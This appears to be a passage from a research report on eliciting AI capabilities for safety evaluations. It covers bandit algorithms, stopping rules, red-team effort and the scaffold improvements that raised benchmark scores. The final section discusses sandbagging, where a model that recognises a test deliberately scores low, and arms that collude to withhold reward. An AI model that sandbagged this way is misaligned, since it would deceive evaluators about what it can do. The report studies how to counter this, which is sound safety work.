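| Every scaffold on all tasks | 69.7 (84%) | 70.9 (99%) |
| Every scaffold on a random half | 69.1 (42%) | 68.9 (49%) |
| Cascade: all tasks only for scaffolds that do well on a fifth of them | 69.5 (47%) | 70.1 (56%) |
| No scores during the search, halving at the end | 67.8 (22%) | 64.0 (23%) |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8 (44%) | 72.3 (46%) |

EvalAlloc matched full evaluation with about half the runs. Its average score was higher than full evaluation's in all eight combinations of benchmark and search program, but each average comes from only three searches. On HoVer, the claim-checking benchmark, results varied by 6 to 8 points from one search to the next, and the cascade did slightly better than EvalAlloc with both programs. The results are therefore stronger evidence that EvalAlloc saves runs than that it finds better scaffolds. With ShinkaEvolve,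 it saved a smaller share of tokens than of runs, using 65% as many tokens as full evaluation, partly because better scaffolds tend to use more tokens per task.

Luo and colleagues also replayed recorded searches to find out which part of the method helped. For scaffolds within 3 points of each other, testing each one on its own random tasks ranked the pair correctly 63% of the time. Testing both on the same random tasks raised this only to 65%, while testing both on the same informative tasks raised it to 73%. Removing the final halving from the full method lowered the average test score by 1.7 points, and replacing the informative tasks with random ones lowered it by 2.9 points.

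A search can end with a mixture of scaffolds instead of a single one. In *CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a bandit algorithm learns to choose a scaffold for each question from a ready-made pool. After 500 to 1,200 training runs, it averaged 81.4% on four mathematics and coding benchmarks, 1.6 points above the best earlier method. An evaluator who reports only the best single scaffold may therefore slightly understate what the model can do with a mixture.

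### Dividing calls among parallel searches

A search for a better program can also get stuck, so another use of bandits is to run several searches side by side and give more calls to the promising ones. Xing, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* with an algorithm called BaSE. Its arms are ten separate searches for a program that solves a geometry problem, such as packing 26 circles into a square. Each pull is one model call that proposes an improved program, and the budget is 512 calls.

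The table shows average results as a percentage of the best published solution. A single search uses all 512 calls on one line of improvement. The last column shows the results when Thompson sampling chooses which search gets the next call.

| Model and problem | Single search | Ten searches, equal turns | Ten searches, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, circle packing | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
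| Qwen3-8B, spacing points | 96.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, triangles | 67.8 | 71.5 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, circle packing | 84.3 | 93.1 | 95.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, spacing points | 84.2 | 95.1 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, triangles | 25.4 | 20.2 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, circle packing | 98.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, spacing points | 98.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

Xing and colleagues report that BaSE improved average results by 12.3% over the strongest of three existing search programs. That figure uses whichever of three bandit rules scored best in each row of the results table, so it also involves picking winners by score. With Thompson sampling throughout, the gain is about 11%. Giving ten searches equal turns produces about half of that gain, so much of the benefit comes from not relying on one search.

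The rest comes from the triangle problem. On the other six rows, equal turns did slightly better on average than Thompson sampling, because of one large loss with Llama. The two triangle results for Thompson sampling also have standard errors of 17 and 21 points, so the evidence that adaptive allocation beats equal turns is weak. Running 5 to 20 searches usually worked best, while 50 left too few calls for each.

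The winner's score isn't inflated in this experiment, because a program can check exactly how good a packing is. Luck affects which packings a search finds, but a packing's score stays the same on retesting. Successes at some dangerous capabilities can also be checked reliably. If an agent breaks into a test network once in 50 attempts, the break-in is real, though a success rate calculated only from the luckiest batch of attempts would still be too high.

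### From similar arms to unlike families

All these studies had cheap tests, similar arms and an automatic grader, but an evaluator comparing prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning may have none of these. Even EvalAlloc's reduced budget was about 11,000 runs. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI's security tasks cost at the 50-million-token limit, that would cost $110,000. TRIPLE's 150 tests would cost only $1,500, but marking them would take 50 hours if an expert needed 20 minutes for each answer.

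Noise also favours the family with more candidates. Suppose a team has 40 prompts and two training recipes, all with a true score of 50%. If each is tested on a separate set of 100 tasks, the best prompt will score about 61% and the best recipe about 53%. Prompting appears to be 8 points ahead only because the team tried more prompts. A bandit algorithm that compares the highest score in each family would then shift effort towards prompting. Testing them all on the same tasks reduces this advantage, and retesting each family's winner on fresh tasks removes it.

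A model fine-tuned on the development tasks will score too high on them, however many there are, because it has already seen the answers. The evaluator therefore needs separate tasks for training, comparing techniques and the final measurement, and may not have enough for all three.

Some tests come closer to mixing families. Mahmud and colleagues' arms combine prompting with repeated attempts, a simple form of scaffolding. Two of Zhou and colleagues' collections mix language models and sampling settings, but each arm is a finished configuration. According to *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026), AutoRAG-HP uses a two-level bandit to tune unlike settings of a document-search system, such as how many documents to retrieve and how much to shorten the prompt. It matched an exhaustive search using about 20% of the queries. PS-PFN's test on five machine-learning workflows included fine-tuning,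 but on tabular data.

These tests give an evaluator good reason to use a bandit algorithm to choose among 30 prompts or 80 machine-written scaffolds on a tight testing budget. But none of them divides one budget among prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, so using a bandit algorithm to decide whether the next week of work should go to scaffolding or to a training run relies on analogy. BaSE's results suggest comparing any such rule with giving each of the three approaches equal turns.

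## Rules for saying that every family has been tried enough

An evaluator has to justify ending the search, whether they followed a bandit algorithm or gave prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning equal turns. "We tried enough" supports a different claim about the model depending on whether it means that the budget ran out, that the team has identified the best technique with some confidence, that no technique raised the model's capability to a dangerous level, or that nothing left to try was worth the effort.

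### Spending a fixed budget by a stated rule

An evaluator can set aside $24,000, write down a rule for dividing it, and stop when the money runs out. Bandit theorists call this the *fixed-budget* setting. It supports a modest claim about how much the team spent, how it divided the money, and what the winning technique scored on fresh tasks.

A reader would also like to know how likely the search was to miss the best technique. That depends on how far apart the techniques' true scores are, which the evaluator doesn't know. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, measure the difficulty of a search by

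$$H=\sum_{i\ge 2}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where Δ<sub>i</sub> is again the gap between the best arm's true average and arm *i*'s. As with *H*<sub>2</sub> in the guarantee for successive halving, a near tie makes the search much harder. Three finished scaffolds that succeed on 60%, 50% and 50% of tasks give an *H* of 200, while 60%, 59% and 50% give 10,100.

If the evaluator knew *H*, there would be a method whose chance of error after *T* trials falls roughly like e<sup>−*T*/*H*</sup>. Carpentier and Locatelli prove that without this knowledge, every method has some problem on which its error is at least roughly

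$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{H\log K}\right),$$

where *K* is the number of arms. The logarithm is about 1.1 for three arms and 3.7 for 40, so not knowing *H* matters little in a choice among three scaffolds and more in a choice among 40 prompts. But an evaluator can't use the formula to put an error rate in a report, because the exact version has a constant of 400 in the exponent.

Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, compares algorithms with a *static oracle*, a hypothetical evaluator who knows the true averages and fixes the ideal share of trials for each arm in advance. With three or more arms, every algorithm does worse than the oracle on some problem, however large the budget. On its worst problem, an algorithm needs at least 17% more trials than the oracle when there are three arms, 67% more when there are eight and 2.7 times as many when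 there are 40. An evaluator therefore can't claim to have used the budget as well as possible just by choosing a good algorithm.

A weaker requirement is that the rule never does worse than an equal split. Qin (2022) asked in *Open Problem* whether any algorithm other than an equal split could meet it. Goldberger cites work from 2025 that found such an algorithm for three or more arms with equally noisy, normally distributed scores.

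The evaluator can still bound the chance of a serious error by choosing the smallest loss that would matter. For example, if the team divides 600 trials equally among three finished techniques, the chance that the technique that scores highest is truly at least 10 percentage points worse than the best is below about 5%, whatever the true success rates are. This holds only for finished techniques whose success rates stay fixed.

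### Naming the best technique with a chosen confidence

In the *fixed-confidence* setting, the evaluator chooses the permitted chance of error, such as 5%, and keeps testing until the results meet it. According to Qin, the algorithm needs rules for choosing the next arm, stopping and naming the winner. The guarantee holds whatever the size of the gaps between arms, because the search runs longer when they are small. With a 5% limit, the evaluator can claim that the named technique is the best of those tested, with at most a 5% chance of error.

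The search can take a very long time to settle a difference that doesn't matter for safety. If two techniques succeed on 60% and 50% of tasks, and each trial uses a new random task, any method with this guarantee needs at least about 520 trials on average. If they succeed on 60% and 59%, it needs about 51,000. At $10 a trial, the evaluator would spend more than $500,000 to find out which technique is one percentage point better.

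Testing both techniques on the same tasks would reduce the number of trials needed. A better remedy is to accept any technique within a stated tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 5 points, the second case takes roughly 1,500 trials instead of 51,000.

The evaluator also can't promise to finish by a certain date. If a release decision is due before the stopping rule is met, the team has test results but no guarantee. Like the guarantees for a fixed budget, this one covers only techniques whose true averages stay the same during testing. It can support a claim about which of three finished scaffolds is best, but not a claim that scaffolding is the best family.

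### Showing that no tested technique passes a danger threshold

Often the evaluator only needs to know whether any technique reaches a level that would change a decision, not which technique is best. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can complete at least 50% of a set of tasks. An evaluator with three finished techniques can then stop as soon as the results show that one reaches 50% or that none does.

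Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple way to plan the test. After *n* independent pass/fail trials, the chance that the observed success rate is too low by Δ or more is at most e<sup>−2*n*Δ²</sup>, and the same limit applies to a rate that is too high. If the evaluator allows a total error of 5% and splits it equally among the three techniques, each needs

$$n=\frac{\ln(3/0.05)}{2\Delta^2}$$

trials, where Δ is the distance between its success rate and the threshold. The evaluator fixes these numbers before testing.

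| True success rate | Distance from 50% | Trials needed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5 points | 819 | Below the threshold |
| 40% | 10 points | 205 | Below the threshold |
| 30% | 20 points | 52 | Below the threshold |
| 60% | 10 points | 205 | Above the threshold |

If the three techniques succeed 45%, 40% and 30% of the time, the evaluator needs 1,076 trials to conclude that all of them fall below the threshold. If one succeeds 60% of the time and the evaluator tests it first, about 205 trials are enough to conclude that it exceeds the threshold, and the other two don't need testing. Ruling out every technique therefore takes many more trials than finding one that exceeds the threshold, and most of those extra trials go to the technique with the 45% success rate because it is closest to the threshold.

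The table assumes that the observed rate equals the true one. A technique with a true rate of 45% will score above 45% in about half of all tests, and those tests will be inconclusive. The evaluator would need about 2,000 trials to have a 95% chance of ruling it out. An inconclusive result isn't evidence of safety, so a report should list inconclusive techniques separately from those the test has ruled out.

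However, the evaluator needs to split the 5% only for the alarming answer, that at least one technique passes, because any of the three could pass by luck. The evaluator can wrongly conclude that none passes only by misjudging a technique that truly passes, and the chance of that is at most the error allowed for that one technique. Each technique can therefore have the full 5% for this purpose, which lowers the numbers to 600, 150 and 38.

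An evaluator who checks the result after every trial and stops as soon as it looks convincing is more likely to reach a false conclusion than one who fixes the number of trials in advance. With a 5% significance test, checking at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%. Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one.

*Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) presents a test for whether the lowest of several averages falls below a threshold. The same approach can test whether the highest rises above one. For techniques with success rates of 45%, 40% and 30% and a threshold of 50%, the paper's formulas imply that any test with at most a 5% chance of error needs an average of at least about 690 trials. The ideal test would divide them among all three techniques, with 76% going to the one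 at 45%. If the best technique is instead at 60%, the minimum is about 130 trials, and the ideal test would use nearly all of them on that technique.

The evaluator doesn't know in advance which case applies. Kaufmann and colleagues address this with Murphy Sampling, named after Murphy's Law. The mirrored version keeps a probability distribution for each technique's true success rate and draws one possible rate from each. Because it always assumes that something dangerous is there, it discards any set of draws in which no technique passes the threshold. It then tests the technique with the highest rate in the set it keeps. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that this leads to the right division of trials in both cases as testing continues.

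They also designed a stopping rule that combines evidence from several arms above the threshold. With three techniques just above 50%, an evaluator could use the combined evidence to reach the alarming conclusion sooner than with any one of them alone.

In *1-identification*, the algorithm must either name one arm that passes the threshold or answer "None". Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, give the example of testing whether any of several new drugs is effective enough to develop further. They divide the trials needed for a positive answer into those that find a promising arm and those that confirm it passes. Finding one takes fewer trials when more arms pass, so an alarming answer comes sooner if many prompts work than if only one does. The evaluator can't reach a "None" answer sooner in this way, because it requires ruling out every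 arm.

Li and Cheung also explain why this is easier than finding the best arm. An evaluator could treat the threshold as a fourth technique with a known score of 50% and look for the best of the four, but would waste trials comparing techniques with each other. Techniques that score 30% and 31% are nearly impossible to rank, but the evaluator can quickly rule out both. A technique almost exactly at the threshold is hard because no reasonable number of trials will show whether it is above or below.

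Clever ways of dividing the trials help less when the budget is fixed. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) proves that no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than an equal split for deciding whether any arm is past a threshold. With three techniques and a very large budget, the guarantee is that an equal split needs at most three times as many trials as an ideal division based on the true rates.

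All these tests rule out techniques only in the form the team tested. Recipe 2, the training recipe that stays at 10% until it has had 10 units of work, would be 40 points below the threshold after 4 units. Thirteen trials would be enough to correctly rule out that version, but the recipe would reach 65% after six more units. More trials at 4 units would make the result more certain but would give no more information about the finished recipe.

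Even a small change to a technique that an evaluator has finished testing can invalidate the result. If a technique has a 45% chance of success on every task, allowing two attempts per task raises the chance to about 70%, provided that the attempts are independent and somebody can recognise a success. An evaluator who has spent 819 trials ruling out single attempts has therefore learned little about what people could achieve by trying again.

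The evaluator could add a safety margin by testing against 40% instead of 50%, which gives some protection against improvements that others might find later. But then the technique at 45% makes the safety case fail, the one at 40% can't be settled, and the one at 30% needs 205 trials instead of 52. The right margin depends on how much further work would raise the scores, which the threshold test doesn't measure.

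### Stopping when nothing left is worth its cost

The Pandora's Box thresholds, at which the expected gain from trying an option equals its cost, also provide a stopping rule. Weitzman introduced these thresholds, or *reservation values*, in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He proved that the best plan is to always try the option with the highest threshold next, and to stop once the best result so far exceeds the threshold of every untried option.

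Weitzman's example is a research department with two possible technologies. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, simplify it by leaving out delays and interest. Alpha costs 15 to develop and is equally likely to save 55 or 100. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha has the higher average saving and the lower cost, yet its reservation value is 70 and omega's is 140, so the department should try omega first. Its expected net gain is 78 if it starts with omega and 75 if it starts with alpha. If omega saves nothing, the department loses little because it can still develop alpha.

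If an option reaches a score of *R* with probability *p* and otherwise fails, and trying it costs *c*, its reservation value is

$$z=R-\frac{c}{p}.$$

Here *c* must be in score points, so the evaluator has to decide how much money a point is worth. Suppose the best score so far is 58 and three options remain. Each one either reaches the score in the table or scores 0.

| Option | Cost | Chance of success | Score if successful | *z* at $500 a point | *z* at $1,000 a point | *z* at $5,000 a point |
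|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | $500 | 20% | 62 | 57 | 59.5 | 61.5 |
| New scaffold | $3,000 | 30% | 70 | 50 | 60 | 68 |
| Training run | $5,000 | 20% | 80 | 30 | 55 | 75 |

With the same evidence about the model, the evaluator's best choice depends on the price per point. At $500 a point, every reservation value is below 58, so the evaluator should stop. At $1,000, the evaluator should try the scaffold and, if it fails, the prompts, but not the training run. At $5,000, the evaluator should start with the training run.

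The claim that nothing left is worth its cost therefore depends on how much someone values a more accurate score. A developer who hopes for a low score has an incentive to set that value low. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) treat the value as fixed by whoever sets the problem, not tuned by the searcher. In a safety evaluation, the regulator or someone else who relies on the result could set it.

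Giving every point the same value may also be wrong. Raising the score from 20 to 30 might change nothing, while raising it from 45 to 55 could stop a release. Xie, Cai and colleagues suggest that future versions could use a curve that gives extra weight to improvements around a critical level.

Weitzman warned that many of his assumptions were unrealistic, and elicitation violates most of the ones he listed. He assumes that options are independent, but a better scaffold can change the value of further training. He also assumes that researchers know the probabilities and costs in advance, can't abandon a half-finished project and never think of a new one. An evaluator usually has to guess the probabilities, and those guesses affect the reservation values as much as the costs do.

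*The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these restrictions by letting the searcher develop each option in stages, pause it and come back later. It also distinguishes results the searcher can keep from results that only provide information. A saved copy of a partly trained model might be usable as it is, while a pilot study usually only shows whether to continue.

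Breaking a project into stages can reverse the decision to stop. Suppose the first $1,000 of the training run pays for a pilot that reveals with certainty whether the rest will succeed. The evaluator then spends the other $4,000 only in the 20% of cases where the run will succeed. At $500 a point, the reservation value of the training run rises from 30 to 62, so the evaluator should run the pilot instead of stopping. Before claiming that fine-tuning isn't worth its cost, an evaluator should check whether a cheap pilot is possible.

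Vu and colleagues prove that trying the option with the highest current reservation value is still optimal if the options are independent and their probabilities and costs are known. They also prove that when one option provides information about another, no rule that values each option separately is always optimal. For example, a failed training run might reveal a fault in the grading program that also affects every scaffold.

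Xie, Cai and colleagues handle related options by recalculating the expected gains after each result. Their rule stops the search when no single remaining option is expected to improve the score by more than its cost. They prove that, if their model of the scores is right, the search does no worse on average than stopping after one trial. The guarantee is weak, but they found that many other stopping rules did worse than that in practice.

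The new rule ranked in the top three of seven rules on 21 to 28 of 35 machine-learning datasets, depending on the price and the search method. Simpler rules, including one that stops after five trials without improvement, did better on two of three image-recognition datasets in another test. The new rule could also stop too soon, so Xie, Cai and colleagues did not let any rule stop during the first 20 trials, when the model of the scores was still unstable. Those 20 trials could be a large share of an evaluator's total, which may be only a few dozen attempts across all the families.

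### Failure types and the effort of real attackers

Two standards from AI evaluation approach the question differently. METR, formerly ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, published example guidelines in March 2024 that base the decision to stop on why the model fails. The evaluator reads the failed runs on the development set and sorts the causes into three types:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions is spurious.
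- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause trouble on another. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens.

Before stopping, the evaluator has to fix every spurious failure or adjust the score for it. The evaluator also has to address all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important causes. A real failure counts as addressed after a good-faith attempt to fix it, even if the attempt doesn't work.

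This rule uses information in the transcripts that a bandit algorithm ignores. Two scaffolds may both score 20%, one because the model can't reason through the problem and the other because its browser crashes. The scores give no reason to prefer either scaffold, but someone who reads the transcripts will see that the second one needs its browser fixed.

METR's guidelines also partly address the problem that a test covers only finished techniques. If a spurious failure appears on the test set, the evaluator can count the run as a success without fixing the fault. Suppose a model succeeds in 90 of 200 test runs, or 45%, and 14 of the failures are spurious. Counting those 14 as successes raises the score to 52%, which would cross a 50% threshold. METR wants to estimate what a moderate amount of further work could achieve without making the evaluator do all of it.

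The second way to finish is harder to defend. If new types of failure keep appearing after the team has fixed five, the model is probably getting further into the tasks, and more work may well raise the score again. The limit of five keeps the process from going on forever but doesn't show that the remaining gains are small. METR wrote that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

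The other standard is to match the effort of the people the evaluator represents, as the EU's Code of Practice requires for misuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that judging the work of a red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, means comparing its labour and skills with those of the real attackers. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors may outnumber all the lone terrorists it represents, and each member is probably more skilled.

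Effort-matching sets the size of the search without requiring the team to exhaust any family. It supports the claim that attackers with similar resources probably wouldn't get much more out of the model. The evaluator still needs a rule for dividing effort among the families, and has to count attackers' effort in person-days. Five people working for 20 business days put in 100 person-days, which one attacker could match in 20 weeks.

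The red team also has to match the attackers as a group, not just a typical attacker. If each of 50 independent attackers has a 5% chance of finding a dangerous technique that the red team missed, there is a 92% chance that at least one will.

The comparison also goes out of date as techniques improve. Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation periodically, which works if the developer keeps the model on secure servers and can respond to a worse result. With an open-weight model, the developer can repeat the evaluation but can't withdraw the model. Redwood Research doubts that any red team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community over time, so the evaluator of an open-weight model also has to forecast future improvements.

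### What an outsider could check

A regulator or independent reviewer who didn't take part in the search can check some of these claims much more easily than others.

| Reason for stopping | What an outsider can check | What remains a matter of trust or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The budget ran out | Whether the spending and each choice followed the stated rule | Whether the budget and the list of techniques were adequate |
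| One technique is best with 95% confidence | The calculation, and the scores in a repeat test | Whether the losing techniques were properly developed |
| No technique passes the threshold | The calculation, and the scores in a repeat test | How much more work would have raised the scores |
| Nothing left is worth its cost | The arithmetic and the price per point | The estimated chances of success |
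| The team addressed the main types of failure | Whether the transcripts match the stated causes | What counts as a major type or a good-faith attempt |
| The team matched the attackers' effort | The team's hours, spending and qualifications | The attackers' numbers, skills and resources |

The threshold claim is probably the most useful to an outsider, because it concerns the decision itself and a second team can repeat the tests. It is more convincing when combined with METR's transcript review, which can reveal that a technique failed for a trivial reason. METR suggests having a third party confirm that every failed test run has a written explanation and is a type of failure the rules accept. It also asks the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team would test that declaration by trying to do better.

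The evaluator has to choose the stopping rule before seeing any results. An evaluator who chooses it afterwards will almost always find a reason to stop when it is convenient. If the threshold test is inconclusive, they may say the budget has run out, and if money is left, they may decide that the remaining options are poor value.

Before the first test, the evaluator should therefore write down:

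- the techniques in each family, and how much work each will get before the team can drop it;
- the budget, including staff hours, and the rule for dividing it;
- the stopping rule, with any threshold, safety margin, permitted error or price per point;
- the development and test tasks, how to grade them, and how many trials each technique will get;
- the estimated chances of success, if the stopping rule uses them.

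The evaluator can give this plan to the outsider, or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the plan. During the search, the team should log every attempt in order, including failures, with its cost, score, transcripts and software version. If the algorithm makes random choices, the team should also log the random seed. The outsider can then replay the search and check that each decision followed from the results available at the time.

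Engineers will still have ideas that aren't in the plan, and a good evaluation shouldn't ignore them. The log should record when the team added each technique and which results the team had already seen. The team can also reserve some of the permitted error for late additions, for example by giving half of the 5% to the first technique, a quarter to the second, and so on. The tenth technique would then need about 2.4 times as many trials to show that it passes the threshold as it would under the equal split among three. The test for showing that it doesn't pass could still use the full 5%.

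## Techniques nobody listed, and models that hold back

A team can use a log to prove that it followed its plan, but the plan covers only techniques that somebody thought of. The plan also depends on the model's scores reflecting what the model can do. More effort on the listed techniques can't fix either problem.

### An endless supply of arms

Standard bandit problems have a fixed list of arms, but in elicitation a language model can keep writing new prompts as long as there is money for the tokens. Theorists model this as a bandit with infinitely many arms. In *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015), the player can either test a known arm again or draw a new one at each step. A new arm's true average reward comes from a distribution called the *reservoir*, which describes how common good and bad arms are.

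No search can promise to find the best arm in an endless supply, but it can promise one from the top few percent. If a fraction α of the supply counts as good, the chance that *n* independent draws include at least one good arm is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n.$$

Fifty-nine random draws have just over a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 5%. Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic when they run a reactor simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and take the most extreme result as a safety limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that this limit tends to be well above the true 95th percentile. This helps an evaluator because the best of 59 draws is usually better than guaranteed.

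| Random draws | Top fraction reached with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Few teams could try 59 training recipes. A team that tries 59 prompts and three training recipes has searched prompting much more thoroughly than fine-tuning.

The evaluator also has to identify which draw is the good one. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018) therefore add a tolerance ε in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* and ask for an arm within ε of the top fraction. Suppose the evaluator wants to be within 10 percentage points of the top 5%, with a 5% chance of error split equally between drawing and testing. That takes 72 draws. Testing every arm equally would take about 575 tasks per arm, or 41,000 runs in total, to guarantee the result whatever the success rates are. Dropping weak arms early usually takes far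 fewer runs.

Only random draws count towards the guarantee. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a paper on choosing settings for computer programs, uses a statistical model to suggest half of the new configurations but doesn't count them. A prompt that an engineer writes after reading the failures doesn't count either, even if it turns out to be the best one. The paper's guarantee holds throughout the search, so the user can stop at any time. With this kind of guarantee, reaching the top 5% with a 5% chance of error takes about 300 random draws.

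### How much the guarantee leaves out

An arm in the top 5% can still score far below the best one. Aziz and colleagues describe the upper end of the reservoir with an exponent β. In the simplest case, with scores from 0 to 1, the share of arms within a distance ρ of the maximum is ρ<sup>β</sup>. An arm at the edge of the top 5% then scores 0.05 below the maximum if β is 1, 0.22 below if β is 2 and 0.37 below if β is 3. The bunching that Rezaei Balef and colleagues found in tabular data corresponds to a β of 1, but elicitation scores may have a higher β.

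"The top 5%" also means the top 5% of whatever the evaluator's sampling method produces. If an evaluator adds 900 careless prompts to a pool of 100 sensible ones, and the careless prompts all score lower, the top 5% grows from the best five prompts to the best 50, which is half of the sensible ones. The guarantee still holds but means much less. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration, and the sampling method is part of that account.

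A second team that also makes 59 draws from the same pool has an even chance of finding something better than the first team's best, by symmetry. If nine other teams each make 59 draws, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them will.

All of this concerns techniques that the sampling method could have produced. If the method only rewrites prompts, it will never produce a training run, however many draws the evaluator makes, and the evaluator also cannot draw a technique that nobody has invented.

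### When outsiders raised the score

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks agents on such tests, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* recounts that about a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini got far better results from the same model with a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team confirmed a score of 78%, which rose to 95% after it corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one impossible task.

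So 36 points of the rise came from better elicitation and 17 from better grading. The table gives the scores before those corrections.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

An evaluator who had compared the two scaffolds on Opus 4.1 would have had good reason to leave Claude Code off the list for Opus 4.5. The leaderboard team doesn't know why the new model was so different. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

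In an older example from security testing, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 95% of the InterCode CTF puzzles they attempted, where Google DeepMind had reported 29% and another team 72%. Those figures come from different models and slightly different sets of puzzles, so they exaggerate the effect of elicitation. A fairer comparison uses only GPT-4o, which solved 26 of 85 puzzles with the basic scaffold when given one attempt at each, and 43 when given ten. With more tools, longer runs, a planning step and written reasoning before each action, it solved 79 when given five attempts. A few answers may have come from memory, since the agent sometimes guessed the solution to an unrelated puzzle.

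None of these techniques was new, and the improvement took weeks of work. Turtayev and colleagues also cite Google's Project Naptime, which used better agent design to raise scores on two of Meta's security tests from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%.

Outsiders' tools don't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured how long a task each model could complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. Opus 4.5 did about as well with Claude Code as with METR's much simpler ReAct scaffold, scoring higher with Claude Code in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. GPT-5 did better with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than with METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of resamplings. Giving Opus four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

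The same model and agent added 36 points on one benchmark but produced no measurable gain on another. METR suggests that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tasks give the agent no human help. Published cases probably overstate the typical gain, because people rarely write up failed attempts to beat someone else's score.

### Looking beyond the list

An evaluator can reserve part of the budget for techniques that weren't in the plan. In the 96-unit example, a quarter would be 24 units, or $6,000. If 20 new ideas in a row don't beat the leading technique, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of ideas from that source would. After five failures the limit is 45%, which is almost useless, and a team may only manage to test five training recipes. The calculation treats ideas as independent draws from one source, so it doesn't cover ideas from somebody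 with a different background.

An outside team helps most when its background differs from the original team's. A team with the same tools and habits would try much the same techniques, and half the time it would win by luck, usually by a small margin. A small win is therefore only weak evidence that the first search was poor, but a 36-point win is strong evidence. The outsiders' score also needs confirming on fresh tasks, for the same reason the original team's does. The CORE-Bench team had kept back a private set of papers to use once agents passed 80%.

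Even an excellent outside team can try only methods that exist, so the evaluator has to repeat the evaluation as new ones appear. Redwood Research notes that when better methods become public, a red team can use them too, so it can keep up with small groups of attackers. There is still a delay between a method's publication and the next evaluation. The CORE-Bench score was out of date within about a week, which suggests repeating a test whenever an important new scaffold appears, not just once a year.

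### Arms with interests of their own

Bandit theory usually assumes that a reward reflects the arm's properties, perhaps with some noise, and that the arm doesn't adjust the reward to influence the player. But a model that recognised a test might deliberately score low to influence the conclusion. Researchers call this *sandbagging*.

Bandit algorithms with guarantees that hold even when an opponent sets every reward don't help when a model holds back. The guarantees limit regret, which compares the player's total reward with what the best single arm would have given under the rewards actually set. If every arm gives zero reward, regret is zero, however much the arms could have given.

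*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies arms that receive a private reward when pulled and choose how much of it to pass to the player, keeping the rest. In the paper's example, one arm receives 1 coin per pull and the other 0.8. If they compete, the better arm can pass on slightly more than 0.8, attract nearly all the pulls and keep about 0.2 per round. If neither arm passes anything to the player, the algorithm pulls them about equally often, and they keep an average of 0.5 and 0.4 per round, which is more than each would keep by competing.

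Braverman and colleagues prove that every algorithm with low regret against an opponent is vulnerable to this kind of collusion. For each such algorithm there are arms that leave the player with a vanishing share of the possible reward, although no arm could gain much by changing its behaviour alone.

They also offer a remedy, in which the player first asks each arm for its average reward, rewarding honest answers. In every later round, the player demands the second-highest average from the best arm, and never pulls that arm again if it refuses. The player earns about as much as the second-best arm could provide, and no method can guarantee more.

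The remedy relies on competition between arms, but in elicitation the same model produces the scores for prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning. Threatening to stop pulling an arm also won't work if the model is holding back to end the search. A further result, more useful by analogy, is that when some arms can't choose their payouts, a modified method earns at least as much as the best of those. An evaluator would therefore like to have an arm whose score doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, and fine-tuning is the main candidate.

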